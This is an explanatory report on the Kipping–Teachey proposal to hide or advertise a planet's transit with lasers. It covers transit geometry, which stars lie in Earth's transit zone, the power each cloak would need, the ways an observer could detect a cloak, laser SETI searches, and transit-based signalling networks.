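# Hiding or Advertising a Planet with Lasers: The Transit-Cloaking Hypothesis

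## What a planetary transit reveals, and who could see Earth's

Transit cloaking would use a laser to hide a planet from distant astronomers. David Kipping and Alex Teachey of Columbia University proposed it in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (2016), published in the *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*. A civilization could fire the laser at another planetary system while its own planet crosses in front of its star, replacing the starlight that the planet blocks so that astronomers there would notice nothing. It could also use the same equipment to send a signal, by replacing only part of the missing light and leaving a dip in brightness with a shape that no known natural object produces.

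### The dip in the light

A transit is the passage of a planet across the face of its star, as seen by a distant observer. At interstellar distances the star is a point of light, so the observer can't see the planet's silhouette and can only measure the star's brightness. Astronomers plot that brightness over time as a light curve, which dips when the planet moves in front of the star. For Earth and the Sun, the dip is only about 84 parts per million, lasts up to about 13 hours, and happens once a year.

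The depth follows from two radii. Star and planet both present a disk to the observer, and the area of a disk is π times its radius squared. Divide the planet's area by the star's, and π cancels:

transit depth = (planet's radius ÷ star's radius)²

Earth's radius is 6,371 km and the Sun's is about 695,700 km, so Earth is roughly 1/109 as wide as the Sun. The fraction of sunlight it blocks during a transit is the square of that ratio, 0.000084, or 84 parts per million. Wells, Poppenhaeger and colleagues (2017), in *Transit Visibility Zones of the Solar System Planets*, give the same value for Earth and about 1 percent for Jupiter, a dip 120 times deeper.

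A star's disk looks brighter in the middle than at the edge (astronomers call this limb darkening), so a planet blocks more light halfway across than it does near the edge. The formula leaves this out by treating the star as evenly bright. For Earth, as NASA's planet-hunting Kepler telescope would have seen it, the middle of the dip is about a fifth deeper than the formula predicts. The bottom of the dip is therefore slightly rounded, though people usually call it flat.

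That floor has a short slope on each side. The first is ingress, when the planet moves onto the star's disk, and the second is egress, when it moves off. For Earth, each lasts about seven minutes if the planet crosses the middle of the Sun.

Observers in different positions see the planet cross different parts of the star's disk. The impact parameter, *b*, measures how far from the centre of the disk the planet passes, in units of the star's radius. At *b* = 0 the planet crosses the centre, and near 1 it only clips the edge. As *b* grows, the path shortens by a factor of √(1 − *b*²), so the transit is shorter too. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence in Earth's Solar Transit Zone* (Heller and Pudritz, 2016) gives the time that the whole Earth is in front of the Sun as 12 hours and 51 minutes at *b* = 0, and 11 hours and 8 minutes at *b* = 0.5. Ingress and egress take longer as *b*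 grows, because the planet crosses the rim at more of a slant.

### What an observer can work out

The depth gives the planet's size only relative to the star, so the observer has to estimate the star's radius separately. The time between transits is the length of the planet's year. From that and the star's mass, the observer can use the laws of orbital motion to calculate the planet's distance from the star, and then how much starlight reaches it. The observer can also calculate the impact parameter and the star's average density by comparing the duration of the whole transit with the duration of the floor.

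A transit light curve reveals a good deal about a planet, but it wouldn't distinguish Earth from Venus very well. Venus dims the Sun by 76 parts per million for an observer in the right place, so the two planets would appear nearly the same size.

To tell them apart, an observer needs a spectrograph, an instrument that spreads light out by wavelength. During a transit a little starlight passes through the thin ring of atmosphere around the planet. Each gas in the ring absorbs particular wavelengths, and at those wavelengths the planet blocks slightly more light, as if it were slightly larger. If the atmosphere is opaque up to a height *h* at some wavelength, the extra depth there is

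((planet's radius + *h*) ÷ star's radius)² − (planet's radius ÷ star's radius)²

For Earth and an *h* of 10 km, this comes to about 0.26 parts per million, roughly a three-hundredth of the already small dip. Measuring it is very hard, but could reveal oxygen, ozone, methane and water vapour. Oxygen or ozone together with methane is a particularly strong hint of life, though Kipping and Teachey point out that processes without life may also produce oxygen. Kaltenegger and Pepper (2020) estimate in *Which Stars Can See Earth as a Transiting Exoplanet?* that a distant observer could have detected that combination of gases on Earth for about two billion years.

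A spectrograph with a higher resolving power picks up finer detail. Resolving power is the wavelength divided by the smallest wavelength difference that the instrument can separate. NIRSpec, a spectrograph on the James Webb Space Telescope, has a mode with a resolving power of 2,700, so at a wavelength of 1,000 nanometres it can separate colours about 0.37 nanometres apart. Resolving power matters for cloaking because a laser emits a much narrower range of colours than a star does.

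Astronomers can also find planets that never cross their stars, for example with the radial velocity method. A planet and its star both orbit their common centre of mass, so the star moves slightly towards the observer and then away, which shifts the lines in its spectrum to shorter and then longer wavelengths. Astronomers use these shifts to calculate the planet's orbital period and minimum mass.

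Direct imaging means photographing a planet as a separate point of light next to its star. Most planets are far too faint for this and disappear in the star's glare. According to Scientific American, the method works for bright planets that orbit far from their stars.

### Who sees Earth cross the Sun

Seen from Earth, the Sun is about half a degree wide. Lines drawn from every point on its disk through Earth and on into space form a narrow cone on Earth's night side, also about half a degree across. Only an observer inside this cone sees Earth in front of the Sun. As Earth orbits, the cone sweeps over a thin band of sky around the plane of the orbit each year, called the Earth transit zone. The date of the transit depends on the star from which it is observed, but it is the same every year, and people on Earth can calculate it in advance.

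Heller and Pudritz put the width of the zone at 0.528 degrees if all of Earth must pass in front of the Sun. Including grazing transits, in which only part of Earth crosses the Sun, adds about 0.01 degrees. The width varies a little along the band because Earth's orbit isn't quite a circle. It is 0.537 degrees where the transit is visible in January, when Earth is closest to the Sun, and 0.520 degrees where it is visible in July.

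A band that narrow covers about 0.46 percent of the sky, which is also the chance that an observer at a random spot could see Earth transit. Everyone else would have to find Earth by the Sun's wobble, direct imaging or some other means, so filling in the transit with laser light would not hide Earth from them.

Heller and Pudritz wrote that even if humanity gave up radio to avoid contact, "we cannot hide from observers located in Earth's solar transit zone". The laser Kipping and Teachey proposed the same year is a way to hide Earth from observers there who rely on transits.

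Several teams have counted the stars from which Earth's transits are visible, using better catalogues each time. The most complete count of nearby stars is in Kaltenegger and Faherty's *Past, Present and Future Stars That Can See Earth* (2021), which used positions and motions from the European satellite Gaia. In the table, G dwarfs are stars like the Sun, K dwarfs are somewhat cooler and smaller, and main-sequence stars are all those in the long, stable middle of their lives. The inner half of the zone is the part where *b* is 0.5 or less and the transit lasts at least ten hours.

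| Source | Stars in the zone | Limit of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Heller and Pudritz | 82 known G and K dwarfs; about 100,000 in a model of the galaxy | 3,260 light-years, inner half of the zone only |
| Wells and colleagues | 1,022 known G and K dwarfs | Visual magnitude 13 or brighter, no fixed distance |
| Kaltenegger and Pepper | 1,004 main-sequence stars, 508 of them in the inner half | 326 light-years |
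| Kaltenegger and Faherty | 1,402 now, 313 in the past 5,000 years, 319 in the next 5,000 | 326 light-years, including white dwarfs and other objects off the main sequence |

The counts differ mostly because the teams counted different things, but the gap between 82 and 100,000 has another cause. Heller and Pudritz took their 82 stars from the older Hipparcos catalogue, which was nearly complete only out to about 260 light-years for stars of this kind, and used the model to estimate how many more there should be.

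Kaltenegger and Pepper's list also omits Wolf 359, which is 7.9 light-years away, much closer than the nearest star on the list, Ross 64, at 28 light-years. Kaltenegger and Faherty's data show Wolf 359 inside the zone now and for about another 430 years. Kaltenegger and Pepper had warned that they might be missing nearby, fast-moving red stars because the Gaia data for such stars were incomplete, which probably explains the omission. In Kaltenegger and Faherty's newer list, 349 of the 2,034 objects have position data of doubtful quality.

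Because stars move, the set of stars in the zone from which Earth's transits are visible changes over time. Ross 128, which is 11 light-years away and has a known planet, was in the zone for about 2,150 years and left it some 900 years ago. Teegarden's Star, at 12.5 light-years and with two planets of about Earth's mass, will enter around 2050 (Kaltenegger and Pepper give 2044) and stay for about four centuries. TRAPPIST-1, which has seven Earth-sized planets, will not enter for more than 1,600 years. Nearby stars cross the zone fastest because their motion across the sky looks larger from here, but even they generally spend more than a thousand years in it. Anyone who wanted to hide Earth from a particular star would therefore have to keep doing so for a long time. The 1,715 objects that are in the zone now or were in it during the past 5,000 years have all already been in a position to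 see Earth transit.

These numbers don't count planets or civilizations. Only seven of the 2,034 objects are stars with known planets. Kaltenegger and Faherty assume that a quarter of the objects have a rocky planet in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which water could stay liquid on the surface, which gives about 508 such planets. Kaltenegger and Pepper, using 10 percent as an example, get about 100 for their smaller sample. Nobody knows how many of these planets, if any, have astronomers.

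Wells and colleagues calculate that a telescope as sensitive as Kepler could detect Earth's transits from about 900 light-years away, given at least three years of continuous data. Distance alone would therefore not hide Earth from such a telescope at any star in the two 326-light-year counts. The team also finds that an observer who can see Earth transit has a 24 percent chance of being in line to see at least one other Solar System planet transit. Observers in line to see both could still detect the other planet if a laser hid only Earth.

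### Who would be looking for transits

Kipping and Teachey reason that because transits have worked so well for human astronomers, astronomers elsewhere may well use them too. Later discoveries support the premise that transits work well. In 2026 the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 6,366 confirmed planets outside the Solar System, and astronomers had found 4,708 of them, or 74 percent, by transit. Radial velocity accounted for 1,200 and direct imaging for 97.

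The second half is less certain because human experience is a single, short case. By Kipping and Teachey's own figures, 95 percent of discoveries from 1995 to 2005 came from radial velocities. A civilization that inferred its neighbours' methods from Earth's in 2004 would have worried about the wobble of its star and hardly at all about transits. Within ten years transits had overtaken radial velocities, largely because of Kepler. It is unclear whether every planet-hunting species settles on transits or eventually moves on to another method.

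Human astronomers are still looking for planets by their transits. NASA's TESS, a satellite launched in 2018 to search the whole sky for transits, had found 936 confirmed planets by the archive's 2026 count. The agency's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope launched on 30 August 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Dark Universe-Seeking Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Launches* (2026). CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* (2026) reported that it was expected to find tens of thousands of planets. It also carries new equipment for direct imaging, according to IPAC's *Ready to Roman* (2026).

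Plato, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft with 26 cameras, is the mission closest to the situation that Kipping and Teachey imagine. ESA built it to study rocky planets in orbits as far out as the habitable zones of Sun-like stars, and Earth would be such a planet to an observer in another planetary system. Plato passed its last major test in July 2026, and ESA's *Plato's electronics ready for space* (2026) gives March 2027 as the planned launch date.

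## How a laser could hide a transit, and what would expose it

Kipping and Teachey describe three cloaks. The broadband cloak uses a laser of one colour to hide a transit from a telescope like Kepler, which adds up light over a wide range of colours. The chromatic cloak uses an array of lasers of many colours to hide the transit at every wavelength the observer can separate. The biocloak leaves the transit visible and replaces only the starlight absorbed by gases linked to life.

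### The broadband cloak

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A lamp that shone equally in all directions would need 84 millionths of that, or 3.2 × 10²² watts, to replace the light Earth blocks during a transit. A laser needs only megawatts because its light travels in a narrow beam, and a telescope inside that beam collects a far larger share of each watt than it does of sunlight, which spreads in all directions.

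The beam does widen on the way, because light waves spread after passing through any opening. Kipping and Teachey take its width at a distance *L* to be

beam width = √2 × *L* × λ ÷ *D*

where λ is the wavelength and *D* is the diameter of the mirror that launches the beam. For orange light of 600 nanometres and a 10-metre mirror, this gives about 26 million km after 33 light-years.

The observer's telescope collects a share of the laser's power equal to the telescope's area divided by the beam's area. Its share of the Sun's power is the telescope's area divided by the area of a sphere of radius *L*. In the middle of the transit, the laser light it collects has to equal the transit depth times the sunlight it collects. The telescope's size appears on both sides of that equation and cancels. So does the distance, because both kinds of light thin out with distance squared. What remains is

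laser power = transit depth × star's power × λ² ÷ (2*D*²)

For Earth this comes to 58 megawatts. The power rises with the square of the planet's radius, so hiding Jupiter would take about 7,000 megawatts.

A laser peaking at 58 megawatts would fool a telescope that recorded all wavelengths equally. A Kepler-like telescope would record only part of the Sun's spectrum, leaving less missing light to replace, and Kipping and Teachey put the peak for that case at about 30 megawatts. In an essay for The New Republic, Kipping compared that to the output of ten wind turbines. To match the missing light throughout the transit, the laser would have to brighten during ingress and fade during egress.

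A 13-hour transit at 58 megawatts takes about 760 megawatt-hours. That averages 87 kilowatts over a year, which is within the 84 to 120 kilowatts that the International Space Station's solar panels generate. The sender would store the energy all year and release it during the transit, and would need the same amount again for each additional target star.

Kipping and Teachey appear to overestimate the laser power by a factor of four, according to a check made for this report. A telescope of diameter *d* has an area of π*d*²/4, but they use π*d*² when they calculate how much sunlight it collects. That would be right only if *d* were the radius, and they treat *d* as the diameter in the matching step for the laser. A simpler calculation supports the lower figure. The beam covers 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of all possible directions, and that fraction of 3.2 × 10²² watts is about 14 megawatts, not 58. The Kepler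 figure would drop from 30 megawatts to about 7.5. The journal abstract gives the same headline powers, so the published figures seem to contain the error. Correcting it would strengthen their case, since the cloak would need less power than they thought.

Their solar panels, on the other hand, look too small. They write that an array of about 10 square metres could power the 30-megawatt cloak, and Kipping spoke of "a few meters squared" in Scientific American's *Lasers Could Hide Earth from Prying Aliens*. Running the cloak at 30 megawatts for ten hours a year would take 300 megawatt-hours, or 34 kilowatts averaged over the year. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so even perfect panels would need 25 square metres. At 30 percent efficiency they would need about 84, and losses in the batteries and the laser would push that past 100. But if the laser power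 is four times too high, the array would need only 20 or 30 square metres, which isn't far from the original estimate.

### Aiming the laser

A narrow beam saves power but is hard to aim. Kipping and Teachey put the required accuracy at about 10 milliarcseconds, or three millionths of a degree. The sender also has to predict where the observer's planet will be when the beam arrives. A sender 33 light-years away sees the observer's star where it was 33 years ago, and the beam takes another 33 years to get there.

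At that distance the beam is less than a tenth as wide as an orbit like Earth's. A sender who knew the star but not the planet's position would have to spread the beam over the whole orbit. That would take about 130 times the power, or roughly 4,000 megawatts by the published figure and 1,000 by the corrected one. Even at 326 light-years the beam is a little narrower than such an orbit, so every star in the counts of nearby stars poses this problem to some degree. The observers' telescope also need not be near their planet. Kepler, for example, trailed Earth around the Sun and fell further behind each year.

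The beam is also brightest in the middle, so a small pointing error would leave part of the dip or add too much light. Kipping and Teachey suggest combining many beams to even out the light, which would also reduce the power each laser has to produce.

A laser on the ground must point directly away from the Sun, which is possible only at night. Earth turns more than halfway round during a 13-hour transit, so the sender would need several sites, each tracking the target through a changing thickness of air. Kipping and Teachey suggest instead putting the lasers in space at L4 or L5, the points on Earth's orbit 60 degrees ahead of and behind the planet. From there the same array could hide any planet in the Solar System, but it would need its own space mission and would be difficult to repair.

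Moving the laser into space would also create a new way to find it. *Model of the Search For Extraterrestrial Intelligence with Coronagraphic Imaging* (2019) describes how direct imaging could separate a laser from its star if the two are far enough apart. A laser on Earth would be in front of the Sun during the transit, where no telescope could pick it out. At L4 or L5, it would appear to one side of the Sun, separated from it by almost nine-tenths of the Earth-Sun distance. Earth reflects roughly a ten-billionth as much light as the Sun emits, so a laser with 84 millionths of the Sun's brightness would be several hundred thousand times brighter than the planet it was hiding.

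### A bright line in the spectrum

The main weakness of the broadband cloak is that all its light has one colour. Kepler was most sensitive over a range about 350 nanometres wide. The laser has to replace 84 millionths of the starlight in that range, which is as much as the star emits in a slice 0.03 nanometres wide. At 600 nanometres, a spectrograph with a resolving power of 60,000 can separate colours 0.01 nanometres apart. In the 0.01-nanometre slice that contains its light, the laser would be about three times as bright as the star. This is another of this report's own checks, and it assumes that the star is equally bright across the range. The possible fourfold error in the laser's power doesn't affect the result, because the observer has to receive the same amount of laser light either way.

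*Optical SETI at ESO in the 2040s* (2025) points out that a sharper spectrograph makes the laser line stand out more, because less starlight falls in the same slice of the spectrum. But a much cruder instrument would also reveal the laser. If the observer splits Kepler's wavelength range into two equal halves, the half without the laser dims by 84 parts per million during the transit. The half with the laser loses the same fraction but gains twice as much, so it brightens by 84 parts per million, which no planet would cause.

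A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2016), an article about the proposal, pointed out that an observer could undo the cloak by leaving out the laser's wavelength. The original dip would reappear, and the observer would also learn that the planet has inhabitants with a laser.

Kipping and Teachey respond that surveys such as Kepler's don't record colours separately. They calculate that a laser tuned for Kepler would still work fairly well against other broadband telescopes, including TESS and Plato, leaving a distortion of less than 15 parts per million. An observer might miss the planet or think it too small to be habitable. Their argument is reasonable for a first survey, but human astronomers routinely follow up interesting stars with spectrographs.

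### Searches for laser lines

Tellis and Marcy (2017), in *A Search for Laser Emission with Megawatt Thresholds from 5600 FGKM Stars*, looked for lines of this kind in about 68,000 spectra. Planet hunters had taken the spectra with the 10-metre Keck telescope in Hawaii, at a resolving power of 60,000. Their software flagged 5,023 candidates, but all had other explanations, such as cosmic rays hitting the detector, flaws in the instrument, and natural emission from stars or Earth's atmosphere.

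Tellis and Marcy tested the sensitivity of their search by adding artificial laser lines to real spectra and counting how many the software recovered. For a beam launched from a 10-metre mirror, the weakest detectable laser ranged from 3 kilowatts to 13 megawatts, depending on the star and the wavelength. For Sun-like stars at wavelengths above 500 nanometres, the threshold was 0.6 to 2.7 megawatts in spectra taken without an iodine filter. A broadband cloak would exceed that range even at the corrected power of 7.5 megawatts.

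Yet the search is only weak evidence against cloaks, because a cloak would almost always be off. A 13-hour transit takes up 0.15 percent of a year. Tellis and Marcy had about 12 spectra per star, with exposures of 1 to 45 minutes, so for any one star they had less than a 2 percent chance of catching a cloak aimed at Earth once a year. Few civilizations would have a reason to aim one here, either. If all 5,600 stars had a planet like Earth in a randomly tilted orbit, only about 26 of those planets would transit as seen from Earth. If all 26 were cloaked, the expected number of detections would be about 0.5. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the sample includes many stars with known transiting planets, whose other planets are more likely to transit too.

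Tellis and Marcy conclude that at most 0.1 percent of warm, Earth-size planets have lasers aimed at Earth that shine all or most of the time.

They also had to ignore wavelengths at which stars and Earth's atmosphere naturally produce bright lines, and they concede that "shy civilizations" could hide a laser there. This would only partly disguise a cloaking laser, because a quiet star like the Sun doesn't normally produce a line three times as bright as the surrounding starlight, and certainly not for 13 hours on the same date every year.

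Later searches have the same gap. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Zuckerman, Ko and colleagues, 2023) found no lasers in 1,983 spectra of 388 stars, at an even higher resolving power of about 95,000. The search accepted only lines that persisted through consecutive exposures. A cloak would pass that test if it was on, but there were only about five spectra per star. *A search for optical laser emission from Alpha Centauri AB* (Marcy, 2022) has the most thorough coverage, with 15,362 spectra of two stars over 14 years, and found no laser brighter than a tenth of the starlight. However, many of those spectra must come from the same nights, and any inhabitants would have a reason to cloak their planet from Earth only if it transited as seen from here.

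### The chromatic cloak

A chromatic cloak avoids the single bright line by using a separate laser for each slice of the spectrum. Kipping and Teachey calculate that this would take a total of about 250 megawatts, roughly eight times the power of the broadband cloak. Much of the increase comes from the infrared, because beams of longer wavelength spread more and need more power to deliver the same amount of light.

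The number of lasers depends on the observer's spectrograph:

number of lasers ≈ resolving power × ln(longest wavelength ÷ shortest wavelength)

The sender would need about 5,700 lasers, which Kipping and Teachey round to 6,000, to hide a transit from the NIRSpec mode that covers 600 to 5,000 nanometres at a resolving power of 2,700. No laser would need more than about 37 kilowatts. They suggest that lasers that sweep quickly through many colours, or emit a broad range at once, could replace some of these.

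A spectrograph with a resolving power of 60,000 would still show separate laser lines, and the transit would remain visible in the untouched starlight between them. Closing those gaps over the same range would take about 127,000 lasers. But the lines would be far fainter than the broadband cloak's, because each laser replaces only the light missing from its own slice. A calculation made for this report puts each line at about 0.2 percent of the surrounding starlight. The noise in most of Tellis and Marcy's spectra was 0.5 to 1 percent per pixel, enough to hide a single line that faint. However, the lines would follow a regular pattern, so an observer who suspected a cloak could look for them by adding thousands together.

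A regular series of lines can also come from the observing equipment. In *A Search for Optical Laser Emission from Proxima Centauri*, Marcy (2021) found "combs" of ten closely spaced lines in 57 of 107 spectra of the nearest star to the Sun. Similar combs then appeared in spectra of other stars, and Marcy traced them to stray reflections from a filter at the telescope.

### A wobble without a transit

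Even a perfect chromatic cloak would leave the star's wobble unchanged. Kipping and Teachey warn that an observer who detected the planet by radial velocity but saw no transit might suspect a cloak.

On its own, a stellar wobble without a transit is very weak evidence of a cloak. The wobble doesn't reveal the tilt of the orbit, and more than 99 percent of randomly placed observers would never see Earth transit even without a cloak.

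The clue becomes strong only if the observer knows from some other measurement that the orbit is within about a quarter of a degree of edge-on. Seeing another planet transit isn't enough to establish this. The orbits of Venus and Earth are tilted 3.4 degrees relative to each other, and by our rough calculation only about 5 percent of the observers who can see Venus transit can also see Earth transit.

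The wobble is more dangerous to a cloak because it reveals when transits should happen. An observer can use radial velocities to work out when the planet passes between the star and the telescope, as human astronomers do when they look for transits. An observer who pointed a high-resolution spectrograph at the star during those hours would catch a broadband laser while it was on. The instrument that measured the wobble would probably have enough resolution, since it would have to be very precise to detect a planet like Earth, which moves the Sun by only about 9 centimetres per second.

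### The biocloak

Kipping and Teachey consider the biocloak perhaps the most effective of the three for hiding, because it leaves the planet detectable. The transit and the star's wobble still agree, and only the atmospheric signal is false.

To work out the laser power needed, they used a model of the height up to which Earth's atmosphere is opaque at each wavelength up to 20,000 nanometres, and calculated the extra transit depth. Hiding the whole atmosphere would take about 1 megawatt. The air is opaque up to at least 6 km throughout that range, so an observer would take the lowest 6 km for part of the solid planet. Leaving that layer uncloaked cuts the power to 607 kilowatts. Hiding only oxygen and ozone takes about 160 kilowatts.

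So little laser light would also be very hard to detect. The table gives the published powers, the same powers after the fourfold correction, and the brightness of each laser line compared with the starlight around it in a spectrograph with a resolving power of 60,000. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Cloak | Published peak power | Corrected power | Laser line compared with starlight |
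|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, against a Kepler-like telescope | 30 MW | 7.5 MW | about 300 percent |
| Chromatic, lasers spaced for a resolving power of 2,700 | 250 MW | 63 MW | about 0.2 percent |
| Biocloak for the whole atmosphere, spaced for 1,000 | 607 kW | 150 kW | about 0.002 percent for 10 km of air |
| Biocloak for oxygen and ozone, spaced for 1,000 | 160 kW | 40 kW | about 0.002 percent for 10 km of air |

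Lasers spaced this coarsely, for a resolving power of 1,000, can cancel only the average effect of oxygen's many narrow, closely packed absorption lines. A spectrograph with much higher resolving power, on a large enough telescope, could still pick out the individual lines.

Kipping and Teachey acknowledge that direct imaging is a more basic problem. An observer who can photograph the planet beside its star can take a spectrum of the planet's own light at other points in its orbit, when the lasers are off. If that spectrum showed oxygen and the transit spectrum didn't, the observer would have evidence of both life and an attempt to hide it.

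### Kipping's reply

Critics made several of these points soon after the paper appeared. Hamish Johnston of *Physics World* reported that some had told Kipping an intelligent observer would easily see through the ruse. In an email that Centauri Dreams published, Kipping answered that "we never intended to solve cloaking from all detection methods in one paper", and that he and Teachey had started with transits because they were the simplest and most successful method. He accepted that direct imaging and the polarization of laser light could defeat the cloak, but expected more advanced civilizations, or later human research, to solve those problems. He told Johnston that others were already working on ways to hide the Sun's wobble and to block direct images of Earth.

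Polarization is probably the easier of the two to fix. Many lasers emit light that vibrates in one direction, while a star's total light is a nearly even mixture of directions. An observer with a polarizing filter could notice the difference, but a sender with many lasers could set them at different angles so that their polarizations cancelled out.

The reply is fair about the wobble and direct imaging, since those are separate methods of finding planets. It doesn't cover the bright line, which would appear in observations of the transit itself if the observer recorded colours separately. The paper offers the chromatic cloak as a way to deal with the line, but its builders would have to guess how finely the observers' best spectrograph will separate colours when the light arrives, decades or centuries later.

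## How a laser could turn a transit into a signal, and what searches have found

The cloak came from an idea for sending signals. Kipping and Teachey wanted to produce, with fewer resources, the artificial transits that the French astronomer Luc Arnold had proposed in 2005. They end their paper by suggesting that a laser may be more useful for advertising a planet's presence than for hiding it.

### Giant objects in front of a star

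Arnold, in *Transit Lightcurve Signatures of Artificial Objects*, suggested that a civilization could attract attention by putting enormous thin sheets into orbit around its star, where other astronomers would find them while looking for planets. He simulated a triangle, a pair of screens and a louvre of six screens, each blocking as much light as a planet slightly larger than Jupiter, and compared their light curves with those of the best-fitting round planets. The triangle's curve differed by only about 100 parts per million. Kepler could probably have measured that over several transits, but a planet with rings can produce a very similar curve. The louvre was easier to recognize because its screens crossed the star's edge one after another, which put ripples in the ingress and egress.

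Arnold thought a group of objects would make a clearer signal than a single object with an odd shape. In one of his examples, eleven Saturn-sized objects cross the star in groups of one, two, three and five.

Korpela, Sallmen and Leystra Greene (2015), in *Modeling Indications of Technology in Planetary Transit Light Curves*, considered structures that would change a transit by accident. Many planets close to small, dim stars probably have one side in permanent darkness, and any inhabitants might light that side with orbiting mirrors. For a planet like Earth, this would take 130 million mirrors of one square kilometre each, which would cost more than $280 trillion to launch. The mirrors would make the transit slightly deeper and longer. Kepler could not have detected the change, but the team calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect it for nearby stars.

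Both schemes need structures with the area of a planet. Arnold (2013), in *Transmitting signals over interstellar distances*, estimated that making a thin iron mask as wide as Earth would take about 10¹⁵ watt-hours, roughly what humanity used in three days in the 2000s. He allowed ten times that, or 10¹⁶ watt-hours, for a set of masks. Kipping and Teachey's laser signal needs 6.9 megawatt-hours per transit, so the energy for a set of masks could power the laser for about 1.4 billion transits.

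The masks do have an advantage over very long periods. Arnold estimates that their transits are visible from about 50,000 stars within 980 light-years. A laser needs a separate beam for each star, and signaling to all 50,000 every year would use as much energy as the masks in about 29,000 years. Arnold thinks masks could stay in orbit for between a thousand and 100 million years, possibly long after their builders had died out.

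### A planet that appears all at once

In a broadcast transit, the laser cancels only the ingress and egress. It brightens during the seven minutes of ingress and then switches off, so the star suddenly appears to dim by the full transit depth. When egress begins, the laser switches on at full power, which ends the dip just as abruptly. It then fades as the planet moves off the star.

Kipping and Teachey considered adding upward spikes to the floor of the transit instead, but a planet passing over a dark spot on its star produces similar bumps. They know of no natural process that could make a planet appear instantly.

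An observer could recognize the signal by trying to calculate the impact parameter, *b*. Let *p* be the planet's radius divided by the star's, and *f* the duration of the floor divided by the duration of the whole transit. When the transit begins and ends, the centres of planet and star are 1 + *p* apart, in units of the star's radius. When the floor begins and ends, they are 1 − *p* apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, half the planet's path is √((1 + *p*)² − *b*²) for the whole transit and √((1 − *p*)² − *b*²) for the floor. Dividing the second by the first gives *f*, and solving for *b* gives

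*b* = √( [(1 − *p*)² − *f*²(1 + *p*)²] ÷ [1 − *f*²] )

For Earth and the Sun, *p* is 0.00916. A transit across the middle of the Sun has an *f* of 0.982, and one at *b* = 0.5 has an *f* of 0.976. No ordinary transit of Earth can have an *f* above 0.982, because the slopes are shortest when the planet crosses the middle. If an observer measured 0.99, the formula would give *b*² = −0.82, making *b* imaginary. A perfect broadcast raises *f* to 1. An unusually fast orbit couldn't produce the same effect, because extra speed shortens the slopes and the floor in the same proportion.

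Astronomers would still have to be careful with less extreme cases. *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (Wright, Cartier and colleagues, 2015) lists ten oddities that could distinguish an artificial object from a planet, and gives natural causes for all of them. Moons, rings, evaporating gas and starspots near the star's edge can all distort ingress and egress. The transits of one Kepler object, KIC 12557548, vary in depth much as those of a rotating louvre would, but astronomers have a natural explanation.

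The laser would peak at about 20 megawatts and run for about 15 minutes per transit. Kipping and Teachey say in one part of their paper that broadcasting takes two orders of magnitude less energy than cloaking, and in another part that it takes three. Their figures support two, since the cloak needs 760 megawatt-hours, 110 times the 6.9 needed for the broadcast. The possible fourfold error in their laser power would affect both figures equally.

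The laser's bright line, which would reveal a cloak, is useful in a broadcast because it would confirm that the signal was artificial. The sender could also encode a message in the beam. But for a planet like Earth, the observer would have to take a spectrum during the right few minutes of the year to see the line.

### Whether Kepler could have noticed

A survey like Kepler seems unable to spot the signal from a planet like Earth, although Kipping and Teachey write that such a survey could spot the signal and that astronomers could start searching Kepler's archive immediately.

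Kepler normally added up each star's light for 29.4 minutes at a time, about four times as long as Earth's ingress. About three times in four, the whole ingress would fall within one exposure. An instant drop would then give the same reading as a gradual one centred on the same moment, so the observer would think the transit was about seven minutes shorter than it was. If the ingress were split between two exposures, the readings would differ only slightly. The table gives the largest possible difference for three planets, treating the star as evenly bright.

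| Planet crossing the middle of a Sun-like star | Transit depth | Ingress | Largest difference in one Kepler exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's size and orbit | 12 ppm | 1.7 minutes | under 0.1 ppm |
| Earth's size and orbit | 84 ppm | 7 minutes | about 2 ppm |
| Jupiter's size, four-day orbit | 10,100 ppm | 17 minutes | about 600 ppm |

Arnold gives Kepler's expected precision as about 100 parts per million for an hour of data, which works out to about 140 for a single exposure. For an Earth twin, the difference between the two transit shapes is about 70 times smaller than the single-exposure figure. Shorter exposures wouldn't solve the problem, because at Kepler's precision an observer would need well over a thousand transits to tell the shapes apart, and Kepler's main survey lasted about four years. TESS records selected stars every two minutes but observes most of them for only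 about 27 days at a time.

For a giant planet close to its star, however, Kepler could have detected the missing slopes within a few transits, and it recorded hundreds of transits for planets with orbits this short.

### When to send and when to listen

Civilizations that have never been in contact can't agree on a time to communicate. Each can only choose a time that the other is also likely to choose, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Kipping and Teachey propose the transit as that time. They compare it to the "water hole", a quiet range of radio frequencies that radio astronomers have long suggested as a natural choice for interstellar communication.

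The sender and observer don't need to agree on a time in advance. If the sender aims a beam directly away from its star, anyone in the beam's path receives it in the middle of the planet's transit, and can predict the date after seeing a few transits. Kipping and Teachey extend the idea to planets that don't transit, where both sides could use the moment when the planet comes closest to passing between its star and the observer.

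They also suggest that a civilization might use the innermost planet in its system instead of its home planet, because a planet with a shorter year transits more often. In the Solar System this would be Mercury, which transits about four times a year. But Mercury's transit is only a seventh as deep as Earth's and its ingress lasts less than two minutes, so the missing slopes would be even harder to detect. The suggestion makes more sense for a system with a giant planet close to the star, although the laser would then need a peak power of thousands of megawatts.

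### A network built on transits

Forgan (2017), in *Exoplanet Transits as the Foundation of an Interstellar Communications Network*, simulated what would happen if many civilizations used transits to make contact. He modelled Sun-like stars orbiting in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre, then repeated the simulation with a wider ring. Every star had one civilization and one planet. Two civilizations could make contact whenever one was aligned to see the other's planet transit.

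At any moment, several hundred civilizations had no contact, and the rest belonged to 35 to 40 separate groups. When Forgan instead assumed that civilizations stayed in touch by other means after their first contact, all of them joined a single network within a million years. If they also told each other about their existing contacts, this took about 300,000 years.

Forgan assumes that civilizations last for more than a billion years, though he thinks a million might be enough if most of them arose at about the same time. Distance is a more serious problem. In two of his simulations, the links needed to connect the groups averaged roughly 16,000 to 33,000 light-years per connected civilization, far beyond the 900 or so light-years at which a telescope like Kepler could detect Earth. Some links crossed the centre of the galaxy. The model shows how often planetary orbits would line up, but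 its timescales apply only to civilizations with far better telescopes than Kepler.

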